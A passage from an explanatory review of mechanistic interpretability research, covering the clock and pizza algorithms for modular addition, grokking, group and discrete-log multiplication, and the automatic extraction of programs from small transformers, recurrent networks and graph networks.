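Two of the attention heads and the MLP neurons do the multiplying. In these two heads, the attention weights and the values are waves of the same frequency, so their products contain terms such as cos(wa)cos(wb). The other two heads mainly strengthen the embeddings. Sums and products of waves at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance of each of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons.

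The team then ablated parts of the computation in the Fourier basis, removing waves instead of neurons, and measured how this changed the loss, the penalty that training minimises. The intact network's loss was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing any other frequency did no harm.
- Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.
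- Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halved the loss. Removing those ten directions raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random.

The parts outside the explanation therefore contribute mostly noise. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. By the three grades used earlier, the work locates the computation and describes it precisely. Formal guarantees of accuracy came later, and only for some small networks.

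### What happens during grokking

The explanation also made it possible to see what was going on while the test accuracy stayed flat. Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five final frequencies remain in its logits, so it falls as the Fourier algorithm forms. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data when those five frequencies are gone, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. They divided training into three phases:

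- In *memorisation*, up to about epoch 1,400, the network fitted the training data without using the five frequencies. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)
- In *circuit formation*, from 1,400 to 9,400, restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved.
- In *cleanup*, from 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised solution disappeared and the test loss dropped suddenly.

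The generalising circuit was therefore in place well before the jump in accuracy. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, seems to drive the change, because the Fourier circuit needs smaller weights than a table of memorised answers. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the networks did not grok. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together.

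Both measures require knowing which frequencies the network will end up with. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) uses a measure that doesn't require this, the *Fourier fraction*. It is the share of the hidden features' total variation that remains after averaging each feature over all pairs (a, b) with the same sum. A feature that depends only on a + b scores 1, whatever its frequency. The measure gives more weight to neurons with larger activations, so it can rise just because existing Fourier neurons grow stronger.

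Four other runs from different random starting weights used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed from run to run. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that in a simpler network without attention, each neuron ends up with a single frequency determined by its random starting weights. The paper calls this a lottery-ticket mechanism.

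### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the algorithm above the *clock* and found that similar networks often learn a different one. They trained transformers on addition mod 59. In one version they fixed the attention shares, so attention only added the vectors for a and b and could no longer multiply anything. These networks still learned circular embeddings and reached perfect accuracy.

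Small networks do modular arithmetic by averaging the positions of the two numbers on a circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 3 sit at 30° and 90°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 60°. The numbers 6 and 10 add up to 16, which is also 4 on the clock, and their midpoint lies at 240°, on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side. All pairs with the same sum on the clock have midpoints on one such line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines are shaped like slices of pizza, in opposite pairs.

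The algebra shows what the network must compute. The midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)),

so it encodes half the angle the network needs, with a sign that may be flipped. Absolute values remove the sign and double the angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU neurons can produce absolute values easily, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting score is

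|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are.

The pizza algorithm fails when a and b are opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. On a clock face, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint but different answers. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but nearly opposite pairs still give weak scores. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network's embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a clock network with three.

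The difference in formulas gives two ways to tell the algorithms apart. In a pizza network, the score of the right answer should vary with a − b. Zhong and colleagues measured this with *distance irrelevance*, which is low when the scores depend on that difference. It was 0.17 for their example pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network. A pizza network also adds the two embeddings first, so a small change to either one should have the same effect on the output. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network. For each isolated circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

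"The Clock and the Pizza" tested what determines which of the two algorithms a network learns by training many networks that mixed learned attention with fixed, uniform attention in varying proportions. Mostly uniform attention produced pizzas and mostly learned attention produced clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to produce clocks, probably because extra width helps the MLP layer more than it helps attention. Some networks near the boundary may use a clock on some circles and a pizza on others.

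The two algorithms don't cover everything the networks learned. Of the transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had embeddings that passed the strict test for being circular. Others had embeddings arranged along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

A network without attention can also avoid the pizza's weakness if it has separate input weights for a and b. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves this for a network with one layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes ReLU(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)), with its own random phases φ₁ and φ₂, and its output weight for the answer c is cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂). Because the ReLU is nonlinear, its output includes products of the two cosines. Averaging over many neurons with different phases cancels every term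 except one proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)), so the probability of a right answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

Even the original network multiplies only approximately. The ideal algorithm multiplies points on the circle as complex numbers, which turns a small circle of inputs into another circle. In *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026) took the version of the network released by Nanda and colleagues and replaced the 113 number tokens with continuous values, one frequency at a time. They measured the distortion on a scale where 0 means none and values above 1 mean that the map has flipped into a mirror image.

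Median distortion at the five frequencies was between 0.30 and 0.45, enough to turn small circles into ellipses about two to two and a half times as long as they are wide. Before training, the typical median was 0.94. About a fifth of the sampled points were flipped at frequency 42, but only about 1% were at frequency 14, all where the two inputs are opposite or nearly opposite on the circle. The pizza algorithm also fails there. This version of the network still answers all 12,769 questions correctly, and on held-out questions at an earlier checkpoint, distortion had almost no connection with the margin by which the network favored the correct answer. The formula cos(w(a+b)) describes very well what the network does with the numbers it was trained on, but it is less accurate for vectors in between, which the network never receives in normal use.

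### From numbers to permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. The rule must be associative, one element must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects also form a group, S₅, whose rule is to carry out one rearrangement after another. Order matters in S₅, so a network that learns this rule can't treat its two inputs as interchangeable.

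*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks learn one algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(g) to each group element g so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. The network would look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them to get ρ(ab), and score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). The trace is largest when that product is the identity matrix, which happens when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock is a special case.

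Chughtai and colleagues found that in a one-hidden-layer network trained on S₅, the traces of two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Using only those traces lowered the loss by 70%. Networks trained from different starting points differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general method but that its details are more or less arbitrary.

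Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and came to a different conclusion. They found that the neurons responded to cosets, which here are sets of permutations that have something specific in common, such as which object they move to first place. Apart from a simple circuit that tracks whether a permutation is even or odd, they found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices.

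Suppose the network must determine whether the combined permutation moves the object in place 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves that object to some place m, and the second moves whatever is in some place k to place 1, so the object ends up in place 1 exactly when m = k. A neuron can check this by assigning the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the possible values of k and the same numbers with the signs reversed to those of m, because the two numbers then add up to zero only when m = k. A positive activation therefore rules out every combined permutation that moves 5 to 1. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, are enough to identify the permutation.

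A ReLU neuron outputs zero for mismatches that give a negative sum, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Stander and colleagues reasoned that replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve the network, and across 128 networks the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they reversed the signs of both inputs' contributions but fell to zero when they reversed only one. They also argued that coset neurons would produce the correlations with traces that Chughtai and colleagues had taken as evidence of matrix multiplication.

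In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. Each representation in these networks has a finite set of vectors that its matrices permute. For S₄, the group of permutations of four objects, the vectors can be the corners of a tetrahedron. For S₅, they can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of vectors from this set, and a complete circuit has a neuron for every pair. A neuron responds to cosets because many permutations move a given vector to the same place, and it uses one representation because both its vectors belong to that representation.

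This account also explains why networks learn two same-sized representations of S₅ at very different rates, which had puzzled the first team. The smallest suitable set of vectors has five members for the common representation and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common one and 100 for the rare one.

To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues tried to turn each one into a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a given network. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅. The coset explanation guaranteed nothing above zero for any of them, although a weak bound doesn't prove an explanation false. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm as described, and found effects in the same direction as before. Passing these interventions is therefore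 only weak evidence for the coset explanation, though failing them could have refuted it. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. In many of the others, they found missing pairs or other departures from the pattern.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all follow the same strategy, which is related to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem says that if two moduli have no common factor, the remainders for both determine any number below their product. For example, a number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, here a set of equally spaced numbers, and 10 is the only number below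 91 in both cosets.

The theorem doesn't help with 113, which is prime and can't be split into smaller moduli. McCracken and colleagues instead replace exact cosets with approximate ones, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. In the example above, where the answer was 17, the group around it at frequency 14 is 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33, in steps of eight. At frequency 35 the group is 46, 88, 17, 59 and 101, in steps of 42 that wrap around at 113. Only 17 is in both groups. Each frequency gives an approximate remainder, and adding the scores across frequencies finds the number that the groups share.

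McCracken and colleagues prove that, if neurons behave as simple waves, a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate the right answer from the rest. For a modulus of 113, this implies that with four random frequencies, the right answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score at least half the time. The number of frequencies in trained clock and pizza networks, and in trained networks without attention, also grew logarithmically with the modulus, whether or not the modulus was prime. The exception is a network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding, which learns every available frequency.

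Whether all these networks use the same algorithm depends on how abstractly we describe them. The clock and pizza algorithms both combine approximate remainders, but they compute them differently and have trouble with different inputs. The shared description helps predict how many frequencies a new network will learn, but predicting which inputs it will handle worst requires knowing which of the two algorithms it uses.

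### The same circuit in other networks

*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a recurrent network also learned the Fourier method, and interventions on its weights showed that high accuracy depended on the frequencies. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that networks whose weights can take only two or three values grokked in much the same way as standard transformers and tended to learn similar algorithms, but the coarse weights added noise that made them harder to interpret. The circuit can also form as part of a larger one. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a transformer has to process variable assignments as well as add, and the activity of one neuron in its second MLP layer almost perfectly matches the theoretical wave for frequency 11.

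Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, found the trigonometric algorithm in a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22. The model received handwritten pictures of two letters, standing for a and b, and had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23, a task on which it also grokked. When each letter had only one picture, the attention layer carried separate waves for a and b at four frequencies, and the input to the next layer contained the products of these waves, with the signs and pairings that the trigonometric identities require.

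With 256 pictures of each letter, the model seemed to do the arithmetic before drawing the answer. Kim and colleagues tested this by giving it a picture of a wrong answer with varying amounts of noise added. With enough noise, the model corrected the answer, but below a certain level it only removed the noise from the wrong letter. They could predict that level well (R² = 0.84) from the point at which activity inside the model stopped being concentrated in a few frequencies.

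### Multiplication and the choice of basis

Multiplication mod 113 seemed for some time to be a counterexample. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found a few dominant frequencies in networks that add, but needed a different measure to track the progress of networks that multiply. The embeddings of the multiplication networks seemed to use all frequencies at once, which suggested a different algorithm that was harder to interpret.

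In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) showed that the disorder came from the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 mod 113, and the exponent is called its *discrete logarithm*. The powers begin 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 17, 51, 40, 7, so the discrete logarithm of 17 is 5 and that of 7 is 8. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, as with ordinary logarithms, except that discrete logarithms wrap round to 0 at 112. For example, 17 × 7 = 119, which is 6 mod 113, and 5 + 8 = 13, which is the discrete logarithm of 6. A network that multiplies can therefore use the same clock as a network that adds, if it arranges the numbers by discrete logarithm.

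Nguyen trained a transformer with the same design and settings as Nanda and colleagues' network, changing only the task and leaving out zero, which has no logarithm. Both analyses below use the same weights and differ only in how the numbers are ordered before the Fourier transform.

| | Ordinary order | Order by discrete logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies that stand out in the embedding | 0 | 4 |
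| Concentration of the embedding in a few frequencies (0 = spread evenly) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their activity at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

One of the four frequencies, 56, makes half a turn at each step, so it only distinguishes even logarithms from odd ones. The other three separate the numbers more finely. Networks for ten different prime moduli showed the same pattern, as did about 80% of the networks that Nguyen trained for 113 from different random starting points. The evidence is less complete than for addition because it comes from examining the weights and activations, with no ablations in the new basis to confirm that the network depends on these frequencies.

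A Fourier analysis with the numbers in their ordinary order shows a multiplying network using every frequency, but this is a result of the ordering rather than the algorithm. Any network's activations can be written in many bases, and an orderly computation may look like noise in all but a few of them. Researchers found the right basis for addition, permutations and multiplication because mathematicians had already worked out the structure of those tasks. Even that knowledge was not always enough. In the disputed case of S₅, a Fourier transform suited to the group identified the representations but did not show what the neurons did with them. A two-layer transformer trained by Nguyen computes aᵇ mod 41 with perfect accuracy, but how it does so is still unknown.

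## Which other small tasks have been worked out, and what makes them readable?

For modular arithmetic, mathematical theory suggested which patterns to look for. Researchers have also worked out how small networks sort lists, match brackets, find paths through trees and compute shortest distances, usually with less guidance from theory. In some of these cases, software largely automated the recovery of the algorithm, so researchers could try one method on dozens of tasks and count how often it succeeded.

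### Sorting lists and matching brackets

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) turned trained transformers into programs in a variant of RASP. Their method first rewrites the whole network as a program, which is exact as long as a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, a step that rescales each vector before a layer reads it. The program has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network, so its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. The method then deletes every line that has little effect on the output, and replaces the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations wherever this does no harm. They count an extraction as successful if the final program gives exactly the same output as the network on at least 90% of inputs.

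The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, and both the networks and the programs were tested on inputs of up to 150. The network that learned to sort has one layer with one attention head. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, it outputs 4, 9, 10, 15 and an end marker, one token at a time. At each step, the head attends to the numbers larger than the one just written, and most strongly to the smallest of them. After writing 4, it attends mainly to 9, with some weight on 10 and 15, and the MLP layer turns this blend into a single output, 9. After 15, no larger number remains, so the attention spreads out, and the MLP layer converts that pattern into the end marker. The method relies on all the numbers being different, as they were in training.

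Huang and colleagues trained this network from ten random starting points. All ten versions could sort longer lists and yielded programs with nearly the same tables of numbers. The MLP step did not match any operation in the researchers' library, so they had to interpret it by looking at sample inputs.

A transformer can learn to find a maximum in at least two ways. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, trained a specially designed transformer to output the larger of two neighbouring numbers. They extracted the formula max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y), which the MLP layer computes. When they removed the MLP layer and trained again, the network learned to attend to the larger number and copy it.

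In the bracket task, the network reads a string nested at most four deep and predicts which symbols may come next. Huang and colleagues extracted a four-line program from a one-layer network. Attention averages over everything read so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers. Since there is only one start marker, its share serves as the unit for counting the others. After "((()", for example, the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so opening brackets lead by two units and the depth is two. The MLP layer permits another opening bracket if the lead is below four, a closing bracket if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is zero.

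Counting is enough here because every string in the data was valid. The string ")(" also has equal numbers of each bracket, and the program does not show that the network could recognise it as an error. The method also worked for depth limits of 2 and 12, where the networks used more complicated versions of the same idea. It failed for a limit of 3 because no linear operation could replace that network's layer normalisation, even though the network made no mistakes at any length.

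### Finite automata and their shortcuts

Matching brackets up to a fixed depth can be done by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and updates its state. A simpler automaton tracks the parity of a string of bits, which is whether it contains an even or odd number of 1s, by switching between two states at every 1. A recurrent network can imitate this automaton directly, with one update per symbol, but a transformer with four layers can't make 100 updates one after another in a single pass.

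A transformer can track an automaton's state through a shortcut instead of updating it one symbol at a time. Each symbol acts as a function from old states to new ones, and the network can combine neighbouring functions without the starting state. By combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, it can process 16 symbols in four rounds. Liu and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that the number of layers needed grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length, and that for many automata a fixed number is enough. The transformers they trained did find shortcuts, but these were brittle on inputs unlike the training data.

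One shortcut for parity is to find the proportion of 1s by averaging and then work out whether the count is odd. On longer strings, the possible proportions lie closer together, so a network that has learned to separate them at length 50 may fail at length 150. The best parity network that Huang and colleagues trained was right on 94% of strings at the lengths used in training, but on only 63% at lengths of 101 to 150 tokens. They couldn't extract a program from it with their method, so they couldn't tell whether it used this shortcut or another.

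They also trained networks on 17 sets of strings that finite automata can recognise. Fourteen networks still worked on longer strings, and nine of these yielded programs. In the easiest cases, such as a run of a's followed by runs of b's, c's, d's and e's, the program needs no attention because a table lists which letters may follow each letter. Two of the three networks that failed on longer strings had to track a count modulo 2 or 3.

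### Finding a path through a tree

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studied a larger network, with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Its input is a shuffled list of the edges of a tree with 16 nodes, followed by a goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node without children. The network has to output the path from root to goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

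Choosing the first step is hard because a node can have two children, and only one of them leads to the goal. Going up is easier because every node has only one parent, so the network starts at the goal and climbs. If the path is 3 → 7 → 12 → 5, it goes from 5 to 12 to 7 to 3.

1. The head in the first layer copies each edge's parent into the position of its child, so the position for 12 also records 7. It also copies the goal, 5, into the final position.
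2. The head in the second layer finds the edge that ends in 5 and copies its parent, 12, into the final position.
3. The next two layers do the same for 12 and 7, which adds 7 and then 3. Having reached the root, the network can output 7 as the next node.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that climb *deduction heads*. If the explanation is correct, the head in layer 4 contributes only the node three edges above the goal, so its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share that node. They tested this with causal scrubbing, swapping each head's output between trees that match in this way. The network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five edges, the furthest that five layers of deduction heads can climb.

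On longer paths, the first four layers still fit the explanation, but the last two do not. The network has two other methods for these paths. One of them uses positions whose content the network no longer needs, such as commas, to climb from other nodes in parallel, and later joins the resulting pieces of path. Replacing the activations at those positions after layer 4 had little or no effect on paths of up to five edges but a large effect on longer ones.

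The other method is a heuristic that favours children of the current node that are not leaves. The heads in the last two layers attend to every edge except those leaving the current node. Each of these edges raises the logit of its parent and lowers that of its child. For most nodes inside the tree, these effects roughly cancel. Leaves are only children, so their logits fall. A child of the current node that has children of its own gets the increase without the decrease. The heuristic works fairly well because long paths in these trees have few branches.

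The account is nearly complete for short paths, but it leaves out exactly how the network combines its three methods on long paths. Brinkmann and colleagues also analysed only inputs that listed the edges from the leaves up to the root, although they saw signs of similar mechanisms for other orders. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same task in one-layer transformers that write out their intermediate steps. Such a network can write the path from goal to root and then reverse it, using a longer output in place of more layers.

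### Fitting a linear rule from examples

In *in-context linear regression*, the input contains pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) that follow a hidden linear rule, and the network has to predict y for a new x. The rule changes with every input, so the network can't store it in its weights.

One approximate method is a single step of gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks. If all coefficients start at zero, a step of size η on the squared error gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for x is η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x). An attention head can compute this sum with x as the query, each xᵢ as a key and each yᵢ as a value, if it uses the raw scores without converting them into shares. Von Oswald and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), trained a single layer of this simplified kind and found that its weights matched the construction. This is weaker evidence about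 standard transformers, which convert scores into shares and also have MLP layers.

### Shortest distances in graphs

A graph neural network keeps a vector for each node of a graph. In each layer, every node collects messages from its neighbours and uses them to update its own vector. The Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a source to every other node, has the same structure. At each step, a node v updates its estimated distance to

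d_v = min over neighbours u of (d_u + w_uv),

where w_uv is the length of the edge between u and v. Researchers call this kind of match between a network's structure and an algorithm *algorithmic alignment*. If the network already takes a minimum over neighbours by design, the main thing left for it to learn is how to add two numbers.

In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) adapted attribution patching to such networks by averaging each connection's estimated effect over all the nodes of a graph. They applied it to a two-layer network that had learned two steps of Bellman-Ford from a few graphs with at most six nodes. Training included an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of the weights and pushes most of them towards zero. Nerem and colleagues had already proved that this kind of training forces the network to implement Bellman-Ford, and worked out that the smallest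 possible circuit has ten parameters.

The method found exactly that circuit among 18,240 connections. On test graphs with up to 200 nodes, the circuit alone had an error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Without the circuit, the error rose to almost 22,000. This experiment mainly validated the method, since theory had predicted the answer. The circuit was also easy to find, because choosing the connections with the largest weights worked too.

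A second experiment produced a surprise. He and colleagues trained a network on Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search together. Breadth-first search determines which nodes are reachable from the source, and here too the network had to carry out two steps. It had a separate input for this task, which marked the source, and it classified every node in the test graphs correctly. The circuit for both tasks had only 11 connections and was almost identical to the Bellman-Ford circuit. The network computes its reachability score as

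2.6463 − 0.2927 × (its internal value for the distance).

It therefore classifies a node as reachable if the internal distance is below about 9, without searching the graph separately. This works because nodes it has not reached keep their initial distance of 1,000. A reachable node with an internal distance above the threshold would presumably be classified as unreachable, but the test set did not expose this problem.

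They also examined a network trained on seven graph tasks at once, with 99,712 connections in its shared part. Circuits containing under 1% of these connections overlapped for related tasks, such as the three that depend on edge lengths. The study does not give a step-by-step procedure for any of the seven tasks. The network was also much less accurate, at 36% on test graphs for depth-first search and 82% to 83% for Bellman-Ford.

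### How often does automatic extraction succeed?

It is hard to judge from individual successes how often reverse engineering works, because researchers seldom publish their failures. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured a success rate by trying to convert recurrent networks for 62 tasks into Python programs. Each task is to turn one or two lists of numbers into another list, for example by adding two binary numbers or reporting the largest number so far.

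For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest network with perfect test accuracy and rewrote its weights in a simpler but equivalent form. They then looked at all the hidden states that occurred. For binary addition, the states form four tight clusters, one for each combination of the current answer digit and the carry. Once the states are labeled this way, the network amounts to a lookup table, and the software searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce it. The extracted program takes the two incoming digits and the previous carry, outputs 1 when an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 when at least two are, which is the addition method taught in school, applied to binary numbers.

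The method produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of the 62 tasks. This figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Fourteen of those programs only copy a number or add several together, and Michaud and colleagues left out every task that their networks could not learn perfectly.

The method failed more often on tasks with more states to track. It succeeded on running sums modulo 3 but failed for every modulus from 4 to 8. It also succeeded on addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and on the parity of the last two or three bits but not of the last four. It failed on division in binary, balanced brackets, and running minimums and maximums.

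Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. In some networks, noise or nonlinearity put a few wrong entries in the lookup table. A person could still see the intended formula, but the software required an exact match. Other networks stored information in continuous quantities, so their states did not form separate clusters, as happened when the task was to report the most frequent number. The computation required also grows quickly with the number of clusters, because the search tries every way of assigning bit strings to them. There are 24 ways for four clusters, 40,320 for eight and about 21 trillion for sixteen.

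Zhang, Bi and colleagues later extended extraction to transformers by designing one whose residual stream is a list of separate numbers, so that features can't overlap. Each attention head ends up copying from a single position, and each small MLP unit normally takes only two numbers as input, which makes it practical to find a formula for the unit. Unlike the method for recurrent networks, theirs can also handle continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object.

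| Study | Networks | Programs extracted | Standard for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues | Recurrent | 32 of 62 tasks | Every answer correct |
| Zhang, Bi and colleagues | Transformers built for extraction | 20 of 24 whole-number tasks | Accuracy of 1.00 to two decimals |
| Huang and colleagues | Ordinary transformers | 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks | Same output as the network on 90% of inputs |
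| Huang and colleagues | Ordinary transformers | 9 of 17 finite-state languages | Same output as the network on 90% of inputs |

These rates don't show steady progress, because the tasks and standards differ. The earlier method for recurrent networks had already succeeded on 21 of the 24 tasks in the second row, so the main gain was a wider range of tasks. The new method still failed on division by 3 and balanced brackets. The figures for ordinary transformers are for the best networks found in a search over many designs.

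*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies the idea to large language models, one attention head at a time. A second language model receives examples of where a head attends and writes Python programs to predict the pattern from the text. Some of these programs can replace the original attention patterns without changing the model's behaviour much. The programs explain where the heads get information, but not what the rest of the model does with it.

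### What separates the successes from the failures?

Researchers often advise choosing a network with few layers, mostly from experience, but the available comparisons only partly support this. Huang and colleagues trained networks with one and four layers to find the most frequent character in a string. The one-layer network's initial translation had 56 lines and the four-layer network's had about 16 million, but both shrank to equivalent three-line programs. The extra layers made the search much larger without making the algorithm more complicated. For copying a list backwards, a four-layer network with one head per layer yielded a program, while a two-layer network with four heads per layer did not.

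Networks that do a single task also seem easier to understand, but here too the evidence comes mostly from experience. The seven-task graph network was harder to read than the Bellman-Ford network, but it also had a different design, less sparse weights and lower accuracy, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of tasks. When breadth-first search was added to Bellman-Ford, the circuit grew by only one connection, but that was because the network learned a solution that didn't handle the second task separately.

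In modular addition, researchers can run the network on every possible input and analyse all the results. This makes an explanation easier to check, but researchers can find one without it. The tree network trained on a small fraction of all possible trees, and the Bellman-Ford network trained on only a few graphs. Which inputs an explanation has to cover may matter more. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were almost perfect at the lengths used in training but failed on much longer inputs, and tried to match their behaviour only at the training lengths. Three networks became simple enough to extract under this restriction, but the other three remained complicated even on inputs they handled well.

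There is better evidence that regularisation, the use of training penalties that favour small or few weights, makes networks easier to read, because it comes from comparing the same network at different times. The Bellman-Ford network worked on large graphs after about 1,000 passes through its training data, but it still needed a much larger circuit. The ten-parameter circuit did not work by itself until about pass 3,000, after the L1 penalty had removed the extra connections. He and colleagues found that these connections had been a necessary part of the earlier circuit, unlike the memorised answers removed by the late cleanup in modular addition. An accurate network may therefore become easier to read with more training. Michaud and colleagues also found that a mild L1 penalty sometimes helped extraction, and Zhang, Bi and colleagues used one to remove duplicate steps from their programs.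 Researchers have since trained larger networks to have sparse weights so that they are easier to read.

Discrete variables make it possible to replace a network with an exact lookup table, but continuous variables can also be readable when their meaning is obvious. One transformer solved a task similar to the most-frequent-number tasks, where extraction had failed. Its attention calculates the share of each character, and the largest share becomes the largest logit. Huang and colleagues recovered this program from all ten networks they trained with different random starts. The earlier failures therefore seem to reflect the limits of one extraction method more than a general obstacle.

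It also helps if the task has a short exact solution in the operations available to the network. Parity takes one line in Python and one simple update in a recurrent network, from which Michaud and colleagues extracted it, but it is much harder for an ordinary transformer. Huang and colleagues expected that networks which had learned a short RASP program would handle longer inputs, and that these would be the networks from which they could extract a program. Among the main networks for their 11 algorithmic tasks, the ones that handled longer inputs were exactly the ones from which they could extract a program.

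The link between handling longer strings and yielding a program is weaker on other tasks. Five networks for finite-state languages handled longer strings but yielded no program, because layer normalisation was essential to how they worked. Ten networks trained to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring characters repeats all handled longer strings, but only seven yielded programs. Extraction can also fail when a short program exists. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023, wrote correct programs from examples for 11 of the 30 tasks on which the recurrent-network method failed.

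When a network's architecture matches the structure of an algorithm, as in the Bellman-Ford network, less of the algorithm has to be learned in training. Changing the architecture can also change which algorithm a network learns, as with the two ways of finding a maximum and with the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition. However, none of these experiments compares the readability of well-matched and poorly matched networks on the same task with everything else held fixed.

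A matching architecture also doesn't guarantee that the trained weights carry out the algorithm. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, a study of texture classification, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) distinguish *generic* explanations, which apply to every network with a given architecture, whatever its weights, from *specific* ones, which describe what a particular set of weights computes. They call the difference the *algorithmic alignment gap*, since ordinary training can leave a network with an architecture modelled on an algorithm but weights that have no clear relation to it. For example, the breadth-first search network's layers suited that algorithm as well as they suited Bellman-Ford, yet its weights compared a distance with a cutoff.

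As a remedy, they propose starting with weights that already carry out a known algorithm and limiting how far training can move them. For textures, the starting algorithm is the scattering transform, which measures how much detail an image has at different scales and orientations. They prove that, under certain stability conditions, an upper bound on the difference between training error and error on new images grows in proportion to how far the weights may move. The bound gives a statistical reason to stay near the starting point, but it doesn't show that the final weights still carry out the original algorithm. A small change in weights can change what a network computes, so researchers would still have to test the trained network.

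## Can a network be divided into simpler parts, or trained to have them?

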